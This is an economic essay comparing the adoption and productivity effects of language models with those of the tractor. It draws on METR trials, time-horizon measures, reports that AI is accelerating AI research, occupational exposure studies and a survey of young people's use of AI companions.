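Payment is an even stricter measure of adoption. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million users in April 2025, 20 million of them paying. Even if all 20 million had been American, they would have been only 6 percent of the population, two and a half years after the launch. Three years after the Fordson, 3.6 percent of farms had a tractor, so by this measure the two spread at a similar speed at first. The ChatGPT figure is out of date, however, and leaves out people whose employer pays for the model they use. Epoch AI cites card-payment data suggesting that nearly 40 percent of American businesses were paying for AI products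 by mid-2025, though the data come from a company whose customers are probably quicker than most to adopt new technology.

### Differences between countries

Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. The average country in their data used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study of 31 technologies, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, put developing economies at 53 percent of the level of advanced ones.

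Language models seem to fit this pattern. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from August 2025. They divided each country's share of the conversations by its share of the world's working-age population, so 1 means average use. Claude had users in more than 150 countries, but the index was 4.6 in Singapore and 2.9 in Canada, compared with 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. These figures cover only one company's product, and people in poorer countries may prefer others. Still, a chatbot can reach almost any country at once and remain little used there, whereas the tractor took an average of 57 years to reach a country.

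### Why language models spread quickly

ChatGPT had a free version from the start, and people could use it on phones and computers they already owned, over existing networks. Appel and colleagues add that users only have to type or speak, with no special training. By contrast, a household that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and one that wanted the internet in 1995 needed a modem and a contract with a provider. Farm households got electricity more than 30 years after cities did, because someone had to build the lines.

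Nobody had to scrap a machine to start using language models, whereas farmers considering tractors had horses with years of work left in them, and factory owners considering electric motors had steam engines that still ran.

Improvements to language models also reach users quickly, whereas a farmer who owned a Fordson and wanted to cultivate corn with a tractor had to buy a different one. Epoch AI found that on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moves to the newest version within two months. Most people benefit less, since around 95 percent of ChatGPT users in April 2025 had free accounts, which mostly gave them weaker models.

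The speed of adoption is weaker evidence that generative AI is useful because the tools are cheap to start using. Bick, Blandin and Deming point out that people will adopt a cheap tool for a smaller benefit than they would need from an expensive one, so generative AI could match the PC's adoption rate without being as useful.

### Why most use is still light

Bick and colleagues express the decision to use AI for a task as a comparison of gain and cost. Worker i uses AI for task t if

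g_t > μ_t + ξ_i + ε_it

Here g_t is the gain in productivity on the task. μ_t is a barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a rule against giving customers' data to an AI company. ξ_i is a barrier particular to the worker, such as weak computer skills, and ε_it covers anything else, such as one person finding AI easier to use for coding and another for brainstorming. Workers use AI for a task if the inequality holds for them, so the share who use it can be well below 100 percent even when the gain is large. Bick and colleagues suggest that such barriers explain why clerical workers use generative AI less than their exposure would predict. Workers with a lot of freedom in how they do their job tend to use it more than predicted.

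The gain itself depends mainly on checking. Suppose that a task takes an employee an hour, that the employee costs $40 an hour, and that a model can do the task for $2. If the employee needs 30 minutes to check the result, the total cost is $22 and the firm saves $18. If checking takes 58 minutes, the total is about $40.70 and the firm would have done better without the model. In general, the model pays if

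c < h − m/w

where c is the time needed for checking, h the time the task takes by hand, m the cost of running the model and w the hourly cost of the employee. Here m/w is 3 minutes, so the break-even point is 57 minutes of checking. A free model would move it only to 60. Cutting the checking time from 30 minutes to 15 would save $10 a task, five times as much as making the model free. This may be part of the reason why Appel and colleagues found that businesses that build Claude into their own software were not very sensitive to price.

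Liability can reverse the result. Suppose that, even with 30 minutes of checking, using the model lets through one extra serious error per 200 tasks compared with the employee working alone, and that each extra error costs the firm $5,000. That adds an average of $25 per task, raising the total from $22 to $47. The firm would then need more thorough checking or a more reliable model. The model can therefore be worth using for internal summaries but not for contracts.

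Many firms also have trouble giving a model the information it needs. Appel and colleagues found that models need the right context for complex tasks, and that this context may be scattered across old databases or known only to employees. They expect some firms will have to modernise their data, at considerable cost, before they can use AI for such work.

Firms may also have to reorganise, as manufacturers did once each machine had its own motor. If a report waits two weeks for a manager's approval, writing it in an hour instead of a day barely shortens the whole process.

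Some of these barriers may shrink with experience. Bick and colleagues found that people who have used generative AI for longer use it for more tasks, and that workers who do one task for which AI is popular are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, which workers make for one clear benefit and which then helps them use it in the rest of their work. If so, people will use AI more as they gain experience. This may already be happening even though average weekly hours have stayed flat, because the average includes many newcomers. If experienced users went from 6 hours a week to 7 while enough new users joined at 2 hours, the average would not change.

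## Software development, where language models have gone furthest

Programmers and computer scientists use generative AI more than almost any other group of workers, so programming is a good test of an argument Deming made in 2024. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* argued that generative AI was to office jobs what steam power had been to farming. Engineers developed steam ploughs in the 1830s, but the machines were expensive and unreliable. A steam-powered thresher also saved a farmer little if horses still had to pull it from place to place. Only the petrol engine and the general-purpose tractor removed the need for horses. Deming expected that generative AI would also need further inventions before it disrupted office work.

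The argument depended on the size of the gains. Trials had found that ChatGPT and similar tools made people 20 to 25 percent more productive at coding, office writing, customer service and consulting tasks. Between 1930 and 1960, by contrast, American farm output per hour of labour rose fourfold. Deming asked whether there was any job in which ChatGPT could make a competent professional four times as productive, and pointed out that the gain for a whole job would be smaller than the gain on particular tasks. The arithmetic is

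overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/a)

where s is the share of working time that the tool affects and a is how many times faster it makes that work. If a tool makes half of a job 1.25 times as fast, the whole job speeds up by only about 11 percent. A fourfold gain requires the tool to affect at least three-quarters of the job, because even if that part took no time at all, the remaining quarter would take as long as before.

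This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, though somewhat unfair to AI, because it compared about two years of chatbots with 30 years in which farmers acquired combines and better seed as well as tractors. Fourfold growth over 30 years averages 4.7 percent a year.

### What trials of programmers found

Early trials of coding tools gave widely varying results. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in laboratory experiments finished programming tasks 21 to 55 percent faster with AI. In a field experiment, developers working on live code completed tasks at a 26 percent higher rate. Other researchers studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types and which reached some developers before others, and found that access to it increased the amount of finished work by about 6 percent. Laboratory tasks are usually short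 and self-contained, so those experiments probably overstate how much the tools help in ordinary work.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, found the opposite in 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they already planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers knew their projects well, so the tools had less to add.

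That August METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19 percent | +2 to +39 |
| Late 2025, original developers | −18 percent | −38 to +9 |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4 percent | −15 to +9 |

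Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they do not establish that AI saved time. But METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than it measured, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. A trial of tractors in 1950 would have had a similar problem, since few tractor owners would have agreed to plough half their fields with horses.

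METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can edit files, run the program and respond to errors. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time saving ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats this as a soft upper limit and believes the real gain in productivity was much lower. People probably give an agent many jobs that they would not have bothered to do by hand.

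### How much code the models write

Daniotti and colleagues measured AI use from the code itself. They trained a program to tell human-written from AI-written code using matched pairs, in which one language model described a human-written function (a self-contained block of code) in English and another wrote a new function from the description. They applied it to 31 million functions in the language Python from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI wrote almost none of the American functions in 2020 and about 30 percent by December 2024, compared with 24 percent in Germany and 12 percent in China. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41 percent of their code and the most experienced users for 28 percent, although employers have since cut back on hiring young programmers in particular.

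Output rose far less than these shares suggest. When the same developer went from no AI use to 30 percent, the number of commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 2.4 percent. Daniotti and colleagues think errors in their detector make this estimate too low, and developers may have spent the time they saved on other things. Still, if writing functions was never the slow part of the job, a tool can write nearly a third of the code and barely change how much a programmer delivers.

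The shares have grown since, most of all inside the AI companies. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's work, so this does not mean that researchers got eight times as much done. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

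A formula economists often use shows how a large increase in code could produce a much smaller increase in research output. Suppose output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3). Eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, then doubles output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If half of that code is padding, output rises to only about 1.6 times its original level. The gain therefore depends heavily on code quality, which a line count does not measure.

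The best answer to Deming's question is that some programmers may now be getting about twice as much done, a gain well above 25 percent but well short of fourfold. But the evidence for a doubling comes from a company that builds the tools, has unlimited access to them and employs people who are unusually good at using them.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

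From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 7 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it recently doubled about every 3.6 months, which raises yearly growth from a factor of about 3.3 to about 10. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

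These estimates are rough for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) revised the measure, it explained that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours that it was using in January 2026, and had estimated the times for the rest. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who joined METR that year, predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by December. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But the uncertainty range for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, and the November figure of 27 hours was close to the original forecast.

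The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's records of its own research show shorter horizons. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, without help. That suggests the agents have a 50 percent chance of completing tasks of around three hours. This horizon is roughly a ninth of METR's top figure, if the two organisations measure time in the same way.

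Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is far larger when the model must succeed 80 percent of the time. Naam extrapolated METR's trend and got a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own figure of up to 27 hours is for 50 percent success and its figure for 80 percent must be shorter. Some of OpenAI's tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. Even so, a model that is reliable only on 12-minute tasks needs a great deal of supervision, which may explain why the measured gains in output are so much smaller than the growth in task length.

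### Why software came first

Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. Automatic checking helps developers train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Because a program either passes its tests or fails them, a computer can score millions of attempts at almost no cost. By contrast, a lawyer has to score a legal opinion, and it may take years to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

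Programming also suited language models because the work was already text on a computer and years of public code were available for training. Programmers had long had tools that run code, report errors and undo mistakes, and developers could connect a model to these tools without redesigning them. The resulting agents are probably the closest thing so far to the further invention Deming was waiting for.

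Tractors likewise reached wheat farms before corn farms, because implements for grain already existed and the early models could not weed between rows. Software is like wheat in this comparison, and jobs in which someone has to judge the result are like corn. Some software work is also harder for language models. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models for users.

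Corn farms had caught up by 1940, after manufacturers redesigned the tractor. Deming's history also describes the slower mechanization of soft fruit picking, most of which people still did at the end of the twentieth century. Grain farmers needed power, which an engine could supply, but picking soft fruit takes precision and an eye for ripeness. If other office work mainly lacks an easy way to check results, language models may spread there as tractors did on corn farms. If it needs judgment that nobody knows how to score, automating it could take as long as automating fruit picking.

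### Comparing rates of improvement

Manuelli and Seshadri's index of tractor quality rose by a little over 2 percent a year, slightly more than doubling between 1920 and 1955. METR's time horizon is growing about tenfold a year. These rates don't show how much faster AI is improving than tractors did, because the index and the time horizon measure different things. The tractor index is based on what buyers paid for features such as engine power, so it is closer to a measure of value. The time horizon is measured in hours of human work on tasks that METR chose.

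A model's value does not rise evenly with its time horizon. Suppose a programmer's week consists of thirty one-hour jobs and one ten-hour job. A model whose horizon grows from half an hour to two hours becomes useful for most of the week. Two further doublings, to eight hours, change very little, but the next one matters because it covers the ten-hour job. The tractor index has a similar fault, since a higher axle was worth a lot to a corn farmer in Iowa and nothing to a wheat farmer in Kansas.

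Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which an extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as an extra degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. OpenAI's figures illustrate the problem. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. According to Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, a fall of 23 percent over roughly four years. In the same period the time horizon grew more than a hundredfold, even at the slower pace of doubling every 7 months.

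Output per hour is a fairer comparison. At their average pace from 1930 to 1960, American farms took about 15 years to double their output per hour. If Kwa is right, Anthropic's researchers doubled theirs within about two years of 2024. No comparable figure exists for programmers in general, and the trials so far suggest a much smaller gain.

### A machine that helps to build the next one

Unlike tractors, which could not design better tractors, language models already write much of the code that AI companies use to develop new models. Improvements in the models could therefore speed up further improvements. Computers have helped engineers design new computers for decades, so this is not wholly new. But people did the designing, and the new claim is that AI will take over that work too.

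The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. The estimated speedup fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

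*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this assessment to estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. The update comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. The group's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

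The group's simpler calculations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and nearly all of them extend a recent trend. The group's earlier forecasting record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 percent.

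Data on OpenAI's pretraining seem to support the idea of an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about five months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

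The post *gw's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The figures fit this quite well. GPT-4 had already brought the loss down to about 0.91 in 2023, and the whole fall up to early 2026 was hardly larger than that one step. If the explanation is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. Kaplan (2026) also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their programming.

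### Compute, testing and customers

Even excellent AI researchers need computer time for experiments, so the formula for Deming's tasks applies here too. If experiments take up 30 percent of a research project and AI cannot shorten them, doing all the other work four times as fast speeds up the project 2.1 times. Doing that work ten times as fast speeds up the project 2.7 times, and the speedup cannot exceed about 3.3 times, however much AI improves.

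By the same reasoning, a lab that has doubled its pace cannot have been spending more than half of its time on work that AI cannot speed up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that the doubling rules out economists' strongest claims about bottlenecks. But Davidson still thinks that a shortage of computing power could slow progress later and that runaway improvement is far from inevitable. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year.

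Testing could be another limit. Anthropic is merging eight times as much code but improving its models only about twice as fast, so something other than writing code is holding it back. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments. OpenAI's agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), and somebody has to decide which of that work to trust.

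Companies could also choose to go more slowly, as Pachocki has told Fortune. He has proposed that AI companies agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures for this purpose. Tractor makers never had a comparable reason to slow down.

AI companies are the first users of their own models, so this argument depends less on customers than most arguments about technology do. The effect on the rest of the economy still depends heavily on them. Tractor design had settled by about 1938, but it took about another two decades for ownership to pass 70 percent of farms. AI researchers seem to expect a similar wait. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI experts whose median date for machines that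 outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates look late now, since the experts answered before nearly all of the progress described here. The 69-year gap is harder to interpret, because it partly reflects the time it takes to put machines to work, but the answers also shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is worded.

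## Whether tractors and language models are general-purpose technologies

Economists who expect AI to take decades to bring economic benefits usually base that view on earlier general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity. A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads its users to invent things of their own. The tractor falls short mainly because it did not spread through most of the economy. Language models meet that criterion and are improving fast, but there is little evidence yet that the businesses using them are inventing things as a result.

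### The tractor

The tractor spread very widely within farming. By 1959 nearly three-quarters of American farms had one, and it ploughed, planted, cultivated and hauled for almost every crop. Engineers built corn pickers and balers to work with its engine and mounted a cotton picker on a Farmall tractor, while farmers enlarged their farms and stopped growing feed. The tractor also improved for decades, although its design had largely settled by about 1938.

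*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 general-purpose technologies, adapted from the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The list runs from the domestication of plants to the internet, and includes the internal combustion engine and the motor vehicle but not the tractor. Leaving out the tractor seems right because it mostly served farming. Builders and loggers used tractors as well, but banks and textile mills had no work for them. The engine also powered cars, trucks, ships, aircraft and generators. The tractor was only one application of the engine, but that alone does not rule it out, since the motor vehicle is an application of the engine too.

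The tractor did behave like a general-purpose technology within farming, but economists use the term for technologies that affect the whole economy. Manufacturers called machines like the Farmall "general-purpose" because one tractor could do most jobs on most kinds of farm, and farming was then a very large sector. The Farmall's history also fits the theory of general-purpose technologies, in which makers and users of the core technology each tend to invest too little because part of the gain goes to the other. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) describes this as a coordination game that can settle into either a virtuous or a vicious circle. International Harvester's near-cancellation of the Farmall looks like the vicious circle, and the rush of improvements after its launch looks like the virtuous one.

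### How many jobs language models could reach

The best-known estimate of the breadth of language models is an early one, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. The title is a pun on the two meanings of the abbreviation, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. They took about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and sorted them into three classes:

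- **E0, no exposure:** a language model would not halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a person with only a chatbot could do the task in half the time or less.
- **E2, exposure with further software:** a chatbot would not be enough, but someone could build software on top of the model that would halve the time.

People who had worked for OpenAI as raters labelled the tasks along with the authors, and GPT-4 labelled them separately. The main score for an occupation is

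exposure = share of E1 tasks + ½ × share of E2 tasks

Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1 and four are E2. Its exposure is 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4. Counting only the E1 tasks would give 0.2, and counting the E2 tasks in full would give 0.6.

On this measure, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. By the human ratings, the second figure falls to 3 percent if E2 tasks get no weight and rises to 49 percent if they get full weight. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, as were jobs that involve a lot of writing or programming. Agriculture had low exposure, as did manufacturing and mining.

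The raters were judging many jobs they had never done. People and GPT-4 agreed in 81 percent of cases on whether a task was E1, meaning a chatbot could already speed it up. But each gave that label to only about 15 percent of tasks, so random labeling at that rate would have produced agreement 75 percent of the time. On whether a task was exposed at all, they agreed in 82 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The estimates are therefore more reliable on which tasks AI might eventually help with than on which tasks are E1.

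In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models re-rate the tasks, now for 2026 systems, which can browse the web and use office software. They weighted the seven sets of ratings to match what people use Claude for. The table compares the results with GPT-4's ratings from 2023.

| Credit for tasks that need further software | Millions of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, 2023 ratings | The same, 2026 ratings |
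|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Half, as in the formula | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 45.0 |

At half credit, the share of workers in highly exposed occupations fell from 27.7 to 23 percent. It fell because the new raters were much more sceptical about software that nobody had built, even though more workers now count as exposed because of the AI system alone. The weighting also affects the result, since without it the new count at half credit would be 39 million. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters, whose work happens live, fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

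Recorded use of language models is broad but uneven. Anthropic (2026) found that by February people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of jobs. But 35 percent of the conversations on its chat website involved computing and mathematical tasks, while the occupations that do such work make up 4 percent of American employment, according to the company's June report (Anthropic, 2026). In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated workers doing each task step by step with a chatbot. They estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47 percent of occupations, but people rarely used Claude for 79 percent of the tasks with large predicted savings. Some workers may use another company's model for these tasks. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles in the simulations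 were privacy rules and companies' closed internal systems.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey distinguish technologies that have many uses from those that are widely used. By 1960 the tractor was widely used for a few kinds of work. Language models have many uses, but most people still use them lightly. Vannuccini and Prytkova used this distinction to argue that AI was not a general-purpose technology. In their data for 2017, fewer than 3 percent of American firms were using or even testing machine learning. About a quarter of firms now use AI, so the objection is much weaker, but it still partly holds because use is concentrated in some sectors. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, report that 31 percent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, compared with an average of 7 percent across all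 sectors.

### Improvement and follow-on inventions

Continued improvement is the easiest criterion to check, because the length of tasks that models can complete has grown so quickly. Baily and colleagues add that improvement matters economically only if it gives users more for the same cost. Much of the early progress failed this test, because developers used more of every input. OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 1,500 times the size of its first GPT model, released two years earlier. But computing also got cheaper. A graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and one that cost $299 in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing therefore fell almost sixtyfold in 17 years, while tractor quality took about 35 years to double.

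Follow-on inventions are harder to judge. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as one, since it gave ordinary people access to models previously available mainly to programmers. They also list coding assistants, software that connects models to robots, and agents that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims. Most of these come from AI and software companies, but in the theory, the important inventions come from the industries that use the technology, as when manufacturers redesigned their factories around electric motors.

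Eloundou and colleagues took the large number of E2 tasks as evidence for this criterion. They estimated that language models alone could speed up about 15 percent of tasks, and models with further software about half. But that is an estimate of how useful such software would be if it existed, not evidence that anyone is building it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) provides better evidence. The company's economists interviewed people at 58 firms that use Claude and found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around the technology. These firms were Anthropic's customers, however, and probably more enthusiastic than most. Baily and colleagues still consider it an open question whether enough firms will reorganise. They cite Bresnahan's finding that earlier kinds of AI spread mainly where little reorganisation was needed, such as in companies that had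 been digital from the start.

### An invention of a method of inventing

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing." Breeders could use the method to produce a new variety for each locality, so one invention led to many. The tractor, which spread across the Midwest in the same decades, helped farmers grow corn but did not help anyone breed it.

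Baily and colleagues explain why the distinction matters with three examples. The light bulb raised output per hour while workplaces were installing it, then stopped adding to growth. If it raised output per hour by 4 percent over 20 years, it added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth during that time. The dynamo added to growth for longer because it led to further inventions, each of which raised output per hour as it spread. The microscope made research more productive. If research normally adds 1 percent a year to output per hour, and a new tool makes research 20 percent more productive, growth rises to 1.2 percent for as long as the advantage lasts.

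"Generative AI at the Crossroads" concludes that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but some of its evidence for the microscope is weak. American patents related to AI rose by half, but they had already reached the higher level by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. These patents also cover inventions in AI itself, so they are weak evidence about whether AI helps people invent other things.

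The evidence from 2026 is more convincing, notably the major results that OpenAI's models have produced in mathematics and METR's finding that model development has sped up at Anthropic. Baily and colleagues had wondered whether models learn a subject's underlying structure or only rules of thumb. The mathematical results make it harder to believe that models learn only rules of thumb, at least in mathematics.

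In most sciences, AI seems to help with only part of the work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), Anthropic examined about 207,000 research sessions and found that data analysis made up 33.7 percent of those with Claude and 48.1 percent of those with Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6 percent of their time on data analysis. Even if AI made it instantaneous, research would go at most about 1.4 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.276)). Scientists in the study rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A larger speedup would require AI to help with those tasks too, and gathering data often means waiting for an experiment.

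### Objections to the label

Economists identified steam and electricity as general-purpose technologies after seeing their effects, and it is much harder to recognise one in advance. Vannuccini and Prytkova note that researchers have also proposed carbon nanotubes and 3D printing, among others. Both have valuable uses, but neither has changed most of the economy. Language models have spread much further than either, though that does not guarantee that people will rely on them for much of their work.

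Agrawal and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models are an application of computing, as the tractor was of the engine. An application can still be a general-purpose technology, as the motor vehicle is, so this doesn't settle whether language models are one. It does affect forecasts of growth, because gains from earlier software are already part of recent productivity growth, and Baily and colleagues think those gains may be fading. Suppose output per hour grows by 1.5 percent a year, and earlier software contributes 0.5 points of that. If its contribution shrinks to 0.2 points, language models must add 0.3 points to keep growth at 1.5 percent.

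Vannuccini and Prytkova prefer to call AI a large technical system, a term for technologies such as telephone networks whose parts depend on one another. AI needs algorithms, chips and data, and a shortage of any of them can hold up the rest. A better model is of little use in a car if the chip that runs it drains the battery. Treating AI as a system draws attention to the high cost of building it and to the power of the few companies that can afford to. The description is useful, and data centres have made it more apt since 2021. But a technology can be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology. Electricity needed power stations, wires and motors, and it is widely accepted as a general-purpose technology.

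Their other arguments have held up less well. They expected delays to come mainly from AI producers, who had to collect data and build products, whereas with earlier technologies the users had to adjust. Since then, the main delays have come from users, who need to check the output, connect their records and change their procedures.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI is a general-purpose technology, but in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they reject the idea that it will therefore transform the economy suddenly. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve very fast without speeding up adoption, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic effects to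 take decades, as those of electricity did.

The gap Wan and colleagues found between what models could do and what people use them for fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The main argument against this view is that AI may do some of the slow work itself. Eloundou and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that language models could help write the software that makes them more useful, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. This is already happening in AI companies and other software firms. A model can write the code that connects a hospital's old databases, but it cannot speed up the regulator's approval of the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore seems most accurate for regulated work and least accurate for software.

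### What follows from the label

If language models are a general-purpose technology, their gains will depend heavily on what their users invent, and their effect on growth should last longer than that of a narrower invention such as the light bulb. Firms will also tend to invest too little in those inventions, because competitors can copy them, such as a better way of organising work. That strengthens the case for public research and shared standards.

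Classifying a technology as general-purpose does not show how fast its gains will arrive or how large they will be. Electric motors took more than 30 years to spread through American factories, while the internet reached most Americans within seven years of opening to commercial traffic. Fogel estimated that the railway, which is on the list of general-purpose technologies, contributed less than 3 percent of American output in 1890. The tractor may have contributed as much or more in 1954, although it is not on the list.

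Classifying a technology as general-purpose also leaves open what happens to jobs. Railways and the internal combustion engine are both general-purpose technologies, but railways increased the demand for horses and the engine ended it. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between tasks where a model would help a worker and tasks where it would replace one. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. In its scenarios, if AI raises growth to as much as about twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. If growth is faster than any in history, the country becomes far richer, but the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers get worse.

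## Social side effects of language models

Tractors displaced tenant farmers in the cotton South and cars brought smog to Los Angeles, effects that their buyers had not chosen. Language models have such side effects too. Researchers know most about loneliness and learning, because they have run randomised trials on both. The evidence on fraud and false text is more about what models can do than about the harm they have done, and the dispute over data centres has so far been mostly a matter of local politics.

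### Companionship and advice

In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital released a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users must have had one.

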